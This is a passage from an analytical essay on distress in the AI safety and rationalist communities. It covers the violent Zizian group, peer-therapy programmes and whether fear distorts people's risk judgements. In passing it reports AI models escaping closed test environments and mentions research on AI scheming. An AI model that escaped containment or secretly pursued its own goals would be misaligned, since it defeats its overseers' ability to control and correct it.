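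Brennan may have cause and effect partly reversed. A group that is already breaking up has more feelings to discuss, and people who are too unwell to write software may prefer talking. A better test would be to list every rationalist house and project that existed in 2015, including the uneventful ones, and record which combined housing, pay and therapy before looking up how they ended. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction was more interesting.

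Taylor's experience at MIRI partly fits the pattern. She spent most of her social life in the community, and the head of CFAR did a lot of debugging, so the person who probed someone's mind might also have power over them. But Taylor had no trouble with an overbooked calendar, and several commenters who knew the organisations thought Leverage had been much worse. Taylor thought Leverage had been better in one respect, because its members could discuss strange experiences openly, whereas people around MIRI called her crazy. Brennan's interviews give reason to doubt that this was better, since at Leverage even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs in demons. A friend can listen patiently to someone who fears demons, and call a doctor, without helping her work out where the demons come from.

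Brennan advises trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it gets, especially if it concludes that hurting people is permissible. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only about a 35% chance of being right at every step. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means working out what their beliefs imply and acting on it. Brennan thinks the Zizians did this, with fatal results.

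### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group named after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities regard as its leader. People associated with the group reject the name. The group is known for strict veganism, theories about conflict between the two halves of the brain, and wanting to prevent harm from AI. Its members broke away from the community around CFAR because they considered it corrupt. At a CFAR event in 2019, masked members handed out pamphlets attacking MIRI and CFAR, and the police arrested them. Taylor wrote that the venue's managers had called the police that day, though a CFAR executive had called them about the group before. The Zizians came out of the rationalist community, but they had openly opposed it for years by the time anyone died.

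Investigators link the group to six deaths, including those of two of its associates. A landlord whom members had allegedly attacked shot one of the two, and a border agent returning fire shot the other.

| When and where | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, shot by the landlord Curtis Lind during an alleged attack on him | Two other members await trial over the attack |
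| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026 |
| 17 January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder has pleaded not guilty to murder |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Teresa Youngblut's companion, surnamed Bauckholt | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder |

The cases have moved slowly. In Vermont, border agents pulled over a car carrying Youngblut and Bauckholt, and prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire (Associated Press, *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*, 2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to CBS News. In July 2026, 18 months after the shooting, Youngblut's lawyer was still asking the court to make the government preserve and share its evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court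 order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). The California trial over the attack on Lind has been postponed several times (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*), partly because of a dispute over whether one of the two defendants is mentally fit to stand trial (Washington Examiner, *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial*).

Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. They face trespassing, gun and drug charges there. Blank got out on bail a year later, Fortune (2026) reported, and in June LaSota's case was waiting for a mental competence evaluation. According to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), the prosecutor who charged Zajko that month said that she had arranged her parents' deaths and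 had not acted alone, but also that he had no "smoking gun" and found the motive hard to explain. Before he charged her, Zajko had written to the press that she did not murder her parents and that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

Little in the public record connects the killings to fear of AI. The victims were a landlord, a couple in their own home and an officer making a traffic stop. None was an AI executive or researcher. According to Hopkins (2025), prosecutors think Snyder killed Lind to prevent him from testifying about the earlier attack, a motive that does not depend on any view about AI.

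Brennan attributes the violence to a different belief, an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to make rational choices) according to which one should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy can prevent fights if everybody knows about it, because nobody gains by threatening a person who will fight back no matter what. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver sees it and has time to swerve. A border agent who stops a car hasn't read the passengers' blogs and doesn't know about their policy, so it can't deter him and only leads to a gunfight.

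Brennan interviewed no former Zizians, because there don't seem to be any, and calls this account speculative. The belief may still have been indirectly related to AI. Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that members saw themselves in a story in which every action had great meaning. Small things then seemed about as important as big ones, so a shootout with the police seemed no more extraordinary than an argument about who had washed the dishes.

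The deaths are also poor evidence of how violent the wider community is. The American murder rate has recently been about five or six per 100,000 people a year, and at that rate a group of 2,000 people would have about one murder in ten years. Investigators attribute four killings to the Zizians, but the killings were not independent, since the suspects knew one another or admired the same person, and the third killing may have happened because of the first attack. It is terrible that a small community produced a violent group, but one such group in a decade is too few to calculate a rate from.

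Snyder's case fits badly with the explanation based on isolation. Before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did what prosecutors allege, he did it without anyone first housing him, employing him or keeping him awake with debugging sessions, and keeping work separate from therapy would not have stopped him. Brennan also recommends that the community talk more about things people should never do, such as murder, however good the argument for them seems. Someone reading alone could at least come across that rule in the same place as the argument.

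## Therapy, peer groups and other practical support

Few people in AI safety end up in a closed group or a psychiatric ward. More typically, they sleep badly, dread work and wonder whom to talk to. As of late 2026, they can apply to a free peer group, search a list of sympathetic therapists and coaches, or ask for help at work. The service that once helped people choose among these options has closed.

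### What still runs

The EA Mental Health Navigator opened in October 2019, after 30% of respondents to a survey of effective altruists said they could benefit from such a service. Volunteers met people one to one, asked about their needs, location and insurance, and looked for suitable help. This advisory service closed for good in early 2024, according to an update from the Mental Health Navigator (2025). Most of the volunteers had left for new jobs, recruiting and training each replacement cost £400–500, and the remaining organiser couldn't run it alone. Two of the charity's trustees also went through personal crises.

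Its lists have survived. Julia Wise, who had supported the project from the start, now keeps a table of therapists and coaches for effective altruists, and a separate site lists free or cheap help for anyone. People can filter the tables themselves, but nobody helps them work out what they need.

Many fellowships employ community health managers, whom participants can talk to about a conflict or a bad week. These managers aren't counsellors. One LessWrong writer who supported the role thought most of them only had time to react to problems.

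The best-documented programme still running is Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab, which teaches cognitive behavioural therapy in small online groups. It took applications for its winter 2026–27 groups until 5 October, and planned to start them in November with AI safety as one of its main priorities. A grant covers the cost, but participants pay a deposit of $200, or under $50 if they are short of money. They get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

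### A peer group from week to week

The organisers put participants in groups of four to six, matched by availability, age and career stage. Each group is led by a volunteer trained by a clinical psychologist, who also supervises the programme. Each week participants read part of a workbook, practise a technique from it and then meet online for 90 minutes to discuss how it went. Including reading and practice, the course takes four or five hours a week. After week 8 the weekly meetings stop, and participants practise on their own until the group meets again in week 12.

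Suppose a participant rewrites every report five times because she is terrified of mistakes. She might write down what she expects to happen if she sends the next one after two drafts, then send it and tell the group the result. If her manager merely corrects a date, she has seen for herself that this mistake did little harm, which reassurance couldn't have shown her. She could do this alone with a book, but it would be easier to put off.

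Meetings seem to keep people involved. Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026) found in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* that participants in the standard format attended 81% to 90% of sessions, depending on the year. In a version with much less guidance, attendance was 51%. Participants chose their own format, though, so the most motivated may have chosen the one with more meetings.

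The programme isn't meant for emergencies like Jessica Taylor's in October 2017, when she needed a hospital. The trial registration, Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024), excluded people in acute crisis and those who rated their own social skills very low.

### The claim of four to eight extra hours

In August, Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote that the programme could raise productivity by four to eight hours a week. The organisation had claimed five to nine hours after its 2023 pilot with 42 people. For 2025, it put the gain at about eight hours a week, about six of them "impactful", after 13.5 hours of meetings.

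Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains how the organisation arrived at its 2024 figure of eight extra hours a week. Participants reported working 2.7 hours more per week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. Two thirds of the gain is therefore based on how productive people felt, and nobody measured their output. A course on perfectionism teaches people to judge themselves less harshly, so participants could rate themselves as more productive while doing the same work as before.

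Of the 59 people who started, eight dropped out and three did not complete the week 12 survey, so the average gain of 7.9 hours covers only the other 48. If the 11 who are missing gained nothing, the average for all 59 would be 6.4 hours.

The lack of an untreated comparison group is a bigger problem. Rethink Wellbeing calls the 2024 study a controlled trial, but every group took some version of the programme, and participants chose which. The organisation acknowledges this, and in 2023 it had named a randomised trial as its next step. Kuhlmeier and colleagues, several of whom work for Rethink Wellbeing, studied 218 people who took the standard course over three years. They also warn against concluding that the programme caused the improvements.

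In the three years of the CBT Lab, average depression scores fell from between 8.6 and 9.9 to between 6.2 and 7.3 out of 24. The programme may have caused much of this drop, but scores could have fallen as much without it, because people tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad. Applicants whose scores are normally around 7 might apply during a rough patch, when they score 9. Most of them would return to 7 within a few months whether or not they joined anything.

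The published results also stop at week 12, about a month after the weekly meetings end. The 2024 registration included a survey in week 16, and in 2023 the organisation planned a follow-up after three to six months, but no later results seem to have appeared. Its estimate that each participant gains $8,900 to $12,100 worth of work assumes the eight-hour gain lasts a year. If the gain faded steadily to nothing over that year, it would be worth half as much.

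The evidence for guided self-help in general is better. Rethink Wellbeing cites randomised trials in which courses led by laypeople relieved distress about as well as ordinary therapy. Those trials make it likely that the CBT Lab helps too, but they can't be used to estimate a number of hours. The most useful comparison for that is *Changes in Workplace Productivity and Estimated Cost Savings* (Lee, Harty and colleagues, 2026). It followed 7,125 employed patients in the Irish health service who took an online CBT course with written feedback from a psychologist, and it used a version of the same productivity questionnaire.

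| | CBT Lab | Irish health service |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score | 1.9 to 2.6 points out of 24 | 2.7 points out of 27 |
| Fall in anxiety score (out of 21) | 1.2 to 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Gain in productivity, in standard deviations | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Untreated comparison group | No | No |

The Irish patients' loss of productivity fell by about 9.5 percentage points, or 3.8 hours in a 40-hour week. The CBT Lab's calculations imply that its participants worked only about 27 hours a week. A gain of eight hours would therefore be nearly 30%, three times the Irish figure, from a similar fall in depression. The Irish patients with the worst symptoms gained the most, whereas CBT Lab participants mostly started with mild symptoms. The lower end of the claimed range is therefore much easier to believe than the upper end, and even the Irish figure includes people who would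 have recovered anyway.

A randomised trial by Rethink Wellbeing looks feasible. *RCT results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a trial of three hours of one-to-one coaching on procrastination that enrolled 117 people. Rethink Wellbeing could draw lots to decide who starts now and who waits three months. With about 100 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations between them.

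A person deciding whether to join needs less certainty than a funder. The course takes roughly 54 hours, so a real gain of only one hour a week would make up for that time in about a year, and she might also feel better. But Rethink Wellbeing once suggested that its programme might outperform the charity evaluator GiveWell's top recommendations at saving lives, assuming participants would donate some of their extra earnings. That estimate holds only if the gain in hours is real, lasts and raises participants' earnings.

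A reader of the 2023 results worried that the programme's message might make people who already feel pressure to be productive feel obliged to show a gain. A colleague of the programme's manager replied by quoting the manager's earlier answer to a similar point. She had written that talk of productivity attracts effective altruists, and that the sessions then work on the belief that a person has to be productive to be worthy. The productivity message is probably good marketing, but it gives participants another reason to report the hours the organisation hopes for.

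### Why people who need help may not get it

Therapists and coaches say they have room for more clients. One coach with ten years in the EA community wrote in August that perhaps a dozen people from the community had ever asked about coaching outside conferences, and fewer than half of them became clients. The coach counted 80 providers on the Navigator's list and 122 members in an online channel for coaches and therapists. If each of the 80 listed providers could take five more people, they would have space for 400.

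The member who started that discussion had looked for a therapist and hadn't found the existing lists very helpful. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said many people who might benefit from its free groups never hear of them, because they don't read the forums where it advertises. Ordinary therapy costs perhaps $100 to $200 an hour, which is a lot for someone between fellowships. Demand for treatment may also be lower than the surveys suggest, since most of Greenberg's respondents had trouble resting rather than a clinical disorder.

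Some people find that therapy doesn't suit them, like Bella in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, whose therapist treated her fear as irrational. In *Knowing too much alone*, a coach in the field describes a milder version of this problem. Before a client can talk about her anxiety, she may have to explain timelines, AI agents and why a particular failure seems plausible, which can take most of a session. Friends often offer reassurance without waiting for the explanation. The coach acknowledges a professional interest in the problem and knows of no study of it.

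Having to explain AI risk to a therapist is a real but mostly temporary obstacle. Losing one session out of twelve to it is tolerable, and a client could shorten the explanation by sending a two-page summary beforehand. The therapist needs to be willing to treat the danger as possibly real, as a good therapist would with a cancer patient, but doesn't need an opinion on compute. If the therapist keeps arguing about p(doom) after the second session, the client should probably look for another.

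Secrecy is harder to deal with. The LessWrong writer who welcomed community health managers also proposed helping researchers who can't talk to an outside therapist about the confidential or dangerous findings causing their stress. A reader asked whether OpenAI really forbids such conversations or whether this was hypothetical. There seems to be no public evidence on how often this happens. A therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't release a client from her own contract, so a cautious employee may say nothing even if no lab would object.

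An employee who can't discuss the details of her work can still tell a therapist, "I saw a test result that frightened me and I can't tell anyone what it was," which gives the therapist plenty to work with. When the details matter, for example because she is deciding whether to report something, she may also need a lawyer. An employer could remove much of the doubt by stating in its contracts which subjects staff may discuss with a licensed clinician.

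Peer groups raise a different privacy problem, because the other members may work in the same small field. Rethink Wellbeing's *Self-care* says the risk is much lower when participants confide in a single partner or discuss only their methods, without using their real names. A researcher who fears that a fellow participant will one day review her grant application might prefer to confide in a stranger.

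The reader who asked about OpenAI also objected that the LessWrong writer's list of proposals put mental health support next to career coaching. The reader was thinking of the criticism that rationalists let the same people be their support group and their research colleagues, as happened at Leverage Research. An ordinary employer's counselling scheme is very different, but staff may reasonably wonder who will learn that they used it.

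Rethink Wellbeing has considered offering its groups through employers as a staff benefit. An employer could pay an outside provider to run the groups without learning who attends, and let staff join groups with people from other organisations. An employee could then tell her group that she dreads the next round of model testing without her manager hearing about it.

### Stress, defeatism and business as usual

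After the attack on Hugging Face in the summer, the LessWrong writer who raised the problem of secrecy called for much more psychological help for people in AI safety. The writer distinguished three problems that need different responses. People under stress push themselves too hard. Defeatists have stopped believing they can succeed. Others accept that the danger is great but carry on as usual and push themselves too little, like someone who expects transformative AI within two years but plans a five-year project anyway.

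The division is useful because advice that helps one person can harm another. A talk on the importance of rest may help an exhausted evaluator but give a complacent colleague an excuse to work less. A commenter added that the right attitude also depends on AI timelines, so advice for someone with a two-year timeline may be wrong for someone with a twenty-year one.

The writer worried most that as more frightened people come to feel they are "in the endgame", some may take desperate measures that do more harm than good. Experienced people who burn out also take years of knowledge with them. The writer had no systematic data, but had often seen colleagues work better after someone dealt with these problems.

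The post is less convincing on why so little happens. It attributes this to inertia, and describes the work as needing neither rare skills nor much money. But the Navigator's advisory service closed because it ran out of volunteers and couldn't afford to train more, while coaches with free hours wait for clients. Someone has to do the dull, permanent work of connecting people who need help with those who can offer it.

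The member who started the August discussion wanted a vetted network of therapists who know the field, training for managers, and informal peer support groups. Coefficient Giving and the EA Infrastructure Fund might pay for such projects. Someone about to enter the field suggested that new staff write down their limits and their risk of burnout before they start and share this with their manager, so that nobody is surprised when they leave work at six.

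A participant from another safety-critical industry described working groups in which people from different companies met regularly to discuss similar technical problems. The meetings made the participant feel less alone with difficult decisions, although emotional support was not their purpose. The AI safety community could set up similar groups cheaply, and people who would never join a therapy group might come.

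### Rest and limits

People can follow Greenberg's advice without a provider. He told 80,000 Hours that even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning doesn't train at full effort every day, because that leads to injury. Many people who work on catastrophic risks do push themselves that hard. One of his respondents described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination. A 70-hour week followed by a 20-hour week gives the same total as two ordinary 45-hour weeks, and the person is miserable half the time, even though the frantic weeks feel productive.

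Greenberg also questioned relying on guilt or harsh self-criticism for motivation. Many high achievers do this, and stopping is frightening because it often works for a while. He suggests experimenting on something small. For example, a researcher who reads papers because she fears looking ignorant could pick one this week because it interests her, or read it with a friend, and see whether she gets as much done.

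For people who feel hopeless, he recommended behavioural activation, a well-tested treatment for depression that doesn't require them to settle first whether humanity will survive. The patient lists things she used to enjoy, predicts how much she will enjoy one of them, does it, and then rates how much she enjoyed it. People with depression usually underestimate their enjoyment.

### Stepping back from the front line

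One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and tells readers not to become alignment researchers if stress is the reason. The writer says they can help in ways that carry less direct responsibility, and should deal with being human first. The writer also argues that people are responsible for results rather than effort, so frantic late-night reading earns no credit by itself. A commenter doubted that alignment research was still the front line, and thought the people who win a halt to AI development might matter more. If so, a stressed researcher who moves into campaigning may not end up with less responsibility.

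Stepping back is good advice for someone who is very distressed and contributes little. It is harder to apply to someone whose work is hard to replace, and the writer accepts that research may still be the right choice for some readers.

In August, one member objected to the estimate of lost output on the grounds that the belief that makes people anxious also makes them work hard. The same objection applies to nearly all this advice, because anything that weakens the belief might produce a calmer workforce that achieves less. That member still supported most of the proposals, and Greenberg would answer that people can keep the belief and change what they do with it.

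The CBT Lab offers a little evidence for his view. In 2024 its participants reported working more hours after the course. One in five reported feeling more committed to effective altruism, and none less. But the people who dropped out didn't answer the later surveys, and anyone who had stopped caring about the cause would have had little reason to finish a course for committed altruists.

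## How far distress affects judgement about AI

Rethink Wellbeing asks its participants how much work they get done. A minister who takes advice from the same people worries instead about whether they can still judge the danger from AI correctly when they are frightened or exhausted.

Critics who say that distress harms the field may mean that it lowers people's output, distorts their beliefs about the risk, or leads them to make bad decisions. Any one of these could be true without the others. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary model tester, has slept badly for a week. If she finishes only half her report, but that half is accurate, only her output has suffered. If she rates the new model as more dangerous than her own results justify, fear has distorted a belief. If she reads the results correctly but sends them to a newspaper without considering how the lab will respond, she has made a bad decision.

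The claim that distress reduces output has the most support, though mostly from self-reports. In Greenberg's survey, for example, 52% felt less effective. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon wrote that a number of people had told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of EA or AI safety. She guessed that this usually made them less useful in the long run. But a researcher who gets less done can still be right about AI, so low output is no reason for outsiders to discount the community's beliefs.

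### Does fear raise people's estimates of the risk?

In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a sad newspaper story about one death gave higher estimates of deaths from other causes, including unrelated ones. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks more pessimistically than angry people did.

Nobody seems to have run a similar test in AI safety. Some surveys of the field have measured distress and others have collected forecasts, but none appears to have compared the two in the same people. Even a strong correlation would not show that distress affects judgement, because someone with a high p(doom) has more reason to be distressed.

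A better study would follow 100 researchers for six months. Each week they would report how they had slept and felt, and estimate both the risk from AI and an unrelated risk, such as a serious train crash in the coming year. If both estimates rose in bad weeks, mood would be the likely reason, since bad news about AI is no reason to expect train crashes. The researchers could also make forecasts that could soon be checked, such as a new model's score on an existing test. The organisers could then see whether anxious people's forecasts were less accurate or only gloomier.

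### Valentine's diagnosis and his deadline

Valentine, a LessWrong writer who co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018, makes the most developed argument that fear distorts the community's beliefs. He thinks much discussion of AI risk covers up emotional pain, and writes that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

The 2022 essay *Here's the exit* offers readers a way to recognise when distress is distorting their judgement. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, it argues that people whose bodies are in a state of emergency are not perceiving reality accurately unless their survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes.

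This is a good test of whether the alarm is useful, but not of whether the belief is true. A man waiting for a biopsy result may have a racing heart all week, although nothing he does in the next few minutes will help. His body is overreacting, but he may still have cancer. Some readers replied that they felt nothing like the state Valentine described but still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

Valentine was more careful in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), where he accepts that the danger is real but asks why people seem so transfixed by it. He suggests that many of them carry pain from before they could speak, which affects how they see the whole world. In his account, when others agree that the situation is horrifying, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they make the story more frightening. Valentine isn't attached to the details of this explanation, and he admits that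 it might be hard for the community to show he was wrong.

Valentine's father had a simpler theory, that people who can't face their own death project it onto the world. Valentine's parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they reacted to later fears about the year 2000 and the Mayan calendar with "This again." False alarms like these justify some caution about new warnings, but less than they seem to. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to look back on it. Some warnings also came to nothing partly because people acted on them, as programmers did before 2000.

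Valentine proposed a way to find out who was right. If the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025, he wants the community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, in which an investor arranges in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level, because she may not think clearly once the price drops.

Several people who replied to Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought he had chosen the wrong date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Valentine, a founder of CFAR, answered that he hadn't known this, because he mostly heard people worrying about the next few years.

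The choice of date matters because reaching it without a disaster is informative only if the forecasters expected one by then. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters are right about where AI is heading. If they gave a 10% chance of an unmistakable disaster before January 2028, reaching that month safely should lower her confidence only to 47%. If they gave a 70% chance, her confidence should fall to 23%. One reply suggested 2032 or 2034 as better dates. Valentine objected that if his diagnosis was right, waiting that long would mean years of pointless suffering.

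The test has also become ambiguous since then. AI models have broken out of tests and settled the Navier–Stokes problem, so it would be hard to argue that the situation is the same as in June 2025. But elsewhere in the post, Valentine described the trigger as more evidence of growing danger than of actual catastrophe, and January 2028 could easily meet that standard. This second standard is too easy to meet, because people would also see growing danger and no catastrophe in the years before a real one.

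One reader proposed a test that doesn't need a date. The reader argued that timelines matter for planning, but matter far more to people drawn to stories of doom, so Valentine's view would gain support if members discussed timelines much more than planning requires. Somebody would first have to decide how much discussion planning requires, though, and short forecasts may also spread because they are surprising. Another reader thought doom could be comfortable for a more ordinary reason, since expecting the world to end gives someone an excuse to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes.

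The replies also contain some evidence that people's feelings follow from their forecasts. One *AI 2027* writer said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". People who needed to be afraid would have been slow to accept that news. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after METR's estimate, even though longer ones had been more pleasant. Forecasters who respond to evidence behave this way, whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right.

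### Do insiders talk each other into it?

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, written a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Nathan Hamiel (2026) calls Coxon's fear of extinction preposterous. He blames social bubbles, which he thinks constantly supply people who predict doom with more predictions of it. He also accuses these people of audience capture, in which writers gradually give readers more of whatever gets attention. In his view, science fiction makes the idea of AI causing extinction feel familiar, and AI companies welcome the idea because it makes their products seem powerful.

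Hamiel's best suggestion is to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. Someone who can't answer may have picked up a feeling from colleagues without the reasons for it. He also objects to equating disempowerment with death, and says his own p(doom) would certainly be above zero if it included disempowerment.

But Hamiel goes too far when he says that such people never give specifics. *AI 2027* is a long scenario with dates for its events, and one of its two endings is human extinction. A critic who finds a step in it implausible can say which step and why, without speculating about its writers' social lives. Hamiel also wrote that there was no evidence yet for AI improving itself in a runaway loop. Two months later, METR guessed that AI was behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic. That is evidence that a runaway loop could begin, though not proof of one.

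Social pressure can also discourage fear. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview, writes that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while people gain status by building something disruptive. An engineer who wants his colleagues' respect may therefore keep his worries to himself. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar there was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If Hamiel is right that people adopt the views around them, some lab employees are probably too calm about AI.

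### Close ties and shifting reference points

People who work on safety full time probably do face pressure towards fear. Transformer quotes a paper on scheming research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. The paper warns that concerned researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that most papers reporting such behaviour come from a small, overlapping group who expect superintelligence soon. It compares this with research on ape language fifty years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists. The paper takes the risk from scheming seriously and calls for better evidence of it.

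Researchers in the field often skip the outside review that might check their judgement. The head of Apollo Research told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 on why researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual places. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

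One advantage of working among friends is that a colleague who knows the project can find an ordinary mistake in an afternoon, while a stranger would need a week to understand the question. But the colleague is less likely to challenge an assumption that she and the researcher both learned from the same mentor.

People can also change without noticing. A university organiser spent the summer of 2026 in a Bay Area office where many AI safety groups work, and wrote that this had changed which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague there was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech of people around him so closely that someone could tell who had influenced him. The organiser was mostly glad of the summer's effects but planned to interview community members' relatives, partners and old friends, who may know little about AI but can compare a member with the person they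 knew before.

A shift of this kind isn't necessarily a mistake. A medical student's idea of which headaches are dangerous also changes after a year on a hospital ward, mostly because she has learned something. A member of the community could check whether her own view changed for that reason by writing down her p(doom) and her reasons for it before she moves to the Bay Area. If the number has doubled a year later and she can't name the arguments or events that changed it, she may have adopted her housemates' view.

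### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if Valentine or Hamiel is right about why some members fear AI, the danger could still be real, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Gloom can also come from a discovery. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Émile Torres, 2026) describes how physicists in the 1850s realised that, under the second law of thermodynamics, the Earth would one day become uninhabitable, and a sense of inevitable doom spread through intellectual life. The law was correct, but Lord Kelvin's estimate of how long the Sun would last was far too short because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. The AI safety community could likewise be right about the danger but wrong about when it will come.

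Some of the community's fear has also followed public events. Fortune (2026) reports that lab employees signed July's letter on pacing AI development after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, whose concern is hard to attribute to an online bubble.

Most people who think AI may destroy humanity have had no contact with the AI safety community. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% of whom considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Respondents lost nothing by giving that answer, and many had presumably seen the films that Hamiel blames. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, but it does make the belief harder to attribute to the habits of one small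 group.

The origin of a belief matters most to people who can't judge the arguments themselves. A machine learning professor can read the case for extinction risk and ignore its authors' feelings. A minister mostly has to count experts, and the count will mislead her if they all formed their views together. If twelve researchers read the same essays, depend on the same funder and discuss the subject over dinner, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve strangers.

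Salamon makes a similar point about emergencies of all kinds. Alarming messages spread easily because people pass them on before thinking them through, and people tend to make worse decisions when rushed. She is therefore warier of a claim that reaches her this way, particularly if acting on it would mean exhausting herself. But she also says this doesn't show that any particular emergency is false, and that the only way to find out is to study the question directly.

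Past predictions are another way to check someone's judgement about AI. The writer Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A minister's office could list claims like this that set a deadline, along with confident statements that AI would never manage some task, and give more weight to people whose predictions came true.

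### The comparison with climate scientists

Climate change also distresses many of the scientists who study it. In 2024 the Guardian surveyed senior contributors to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 380 replied. More than three quarters expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century, and many described feeling hopeless, angry or afraid.

The distress of AI safety researchers does little to discredit their findings, even if a sceptic could also accuse them of groupthink because they attend the same conferences and review one another's papers. People who don't share the distress can still check the findings.

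Other researchers can check some findings in AI safety. If testers report that a model can break into a simulated company network, a second team can repeat the test. But nobody can yet measure how a superintelligent system would behave, so the claims that frighten people most are the hardest to check.

The climate scientists' forecast mixes the two kinds of claim. They can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. To forecast 2.5°C of warming, they also have to guess how fast governments will cut emissions, and despair could affect that guess as easily as a guess about whether AI labs will slow down. Advisers in either field could help by separating the two. Ruth might write on one page what the model did in her tests, and on another what she expects its successors to do. A reader who suspects she is frightened could then discount the second page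 and still use the first.

### How departures can change the average

Distress could also change the community's overall opinion without changing anyone's mind, by influencing who stays. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 50 put p(doom) at 50% and 50 put it at 10%, for an average of 30%. If 25 of them leave, the average among those who remain could be anywhere from about 23%, if everyone who left was in the 50% group, to about 37%, if everyone who left was in the 10% group.

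| | Remaining at 50% | Remaining at 10% | Average p(doom) | View of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 50 | 50 | 30% | None |
| 40% of the gloomier group and 10% of the calmer group leave | 30 | 45 | 26% | 10% |
| 10% of the gloomier group and 40% of the calmer group leave | 45 | 30 | 34% | 50% |

The average moves by only four percentage points in either direction, but a journalist who asked what most researchers in the field believe would hear "10%" in one case and "50%" in the other, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. If both groups lost the same share of their members, the average would stay at 30%.

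Despair might drive out people with a high p(doom), or people with a low one might leave because they find the work less urgent and their colleagues depressing. Nobody knows which is more common. Coxon's resignation removed one very worried person from Anthropic, so a staff survey the following week would have shown very slightly less worry on average. Recruitment also affects who is surveyed, probably more strongly, since people rarely join the field unless they are already worried.

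Researchers could detect whether departures are changing the average by surveying the same people every year, including those who leave. If the average among those who remain fell from 30% to 26% but nobody had changed their answer, policymakers should ignore the fall.

### Acting as if it were an emergency

Someone with an accurate p(doom) can still make bad decisions because of it. Salamon knew people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. She thought this made sense only if the emergency would be short and they knew what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help someone with a deadline in five hours, but not someone who wants to get as much as possible done in a year. Giving up reading, friends and exercise is also unwise for someone without a reliable plan, because she may later need the abilities they help maintain.

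A simple example illustrates both conditions. Suppose a researcher who works steadily does one year's worth of work every year. If she exhausts herself this year, she does 1.3 years' worth, but only 0.8 years' worth in each later year.

| Situation | Useful work if she exhausts herself first | Useful work if she works steadily |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the right approach and has two years | 2.1 | 2.0 |
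| She knows the right approach and has three years | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| She has two years, but only a one-in-five chance of picking the right approach in the first | 1.06 | 1.2 |

In the last row, she learns the right approach at the end of the first year. By then she is tired and has probably spent her extra effort on the wrong one. The shorter forecasts of November 2026 only partly weaken Salamon's argument, because she put more weight on this lack of a reliable plan than on timelines. AISI's strained testers may be closer to the first row, since they have a clear task and a fixed date, but another release usually follows.

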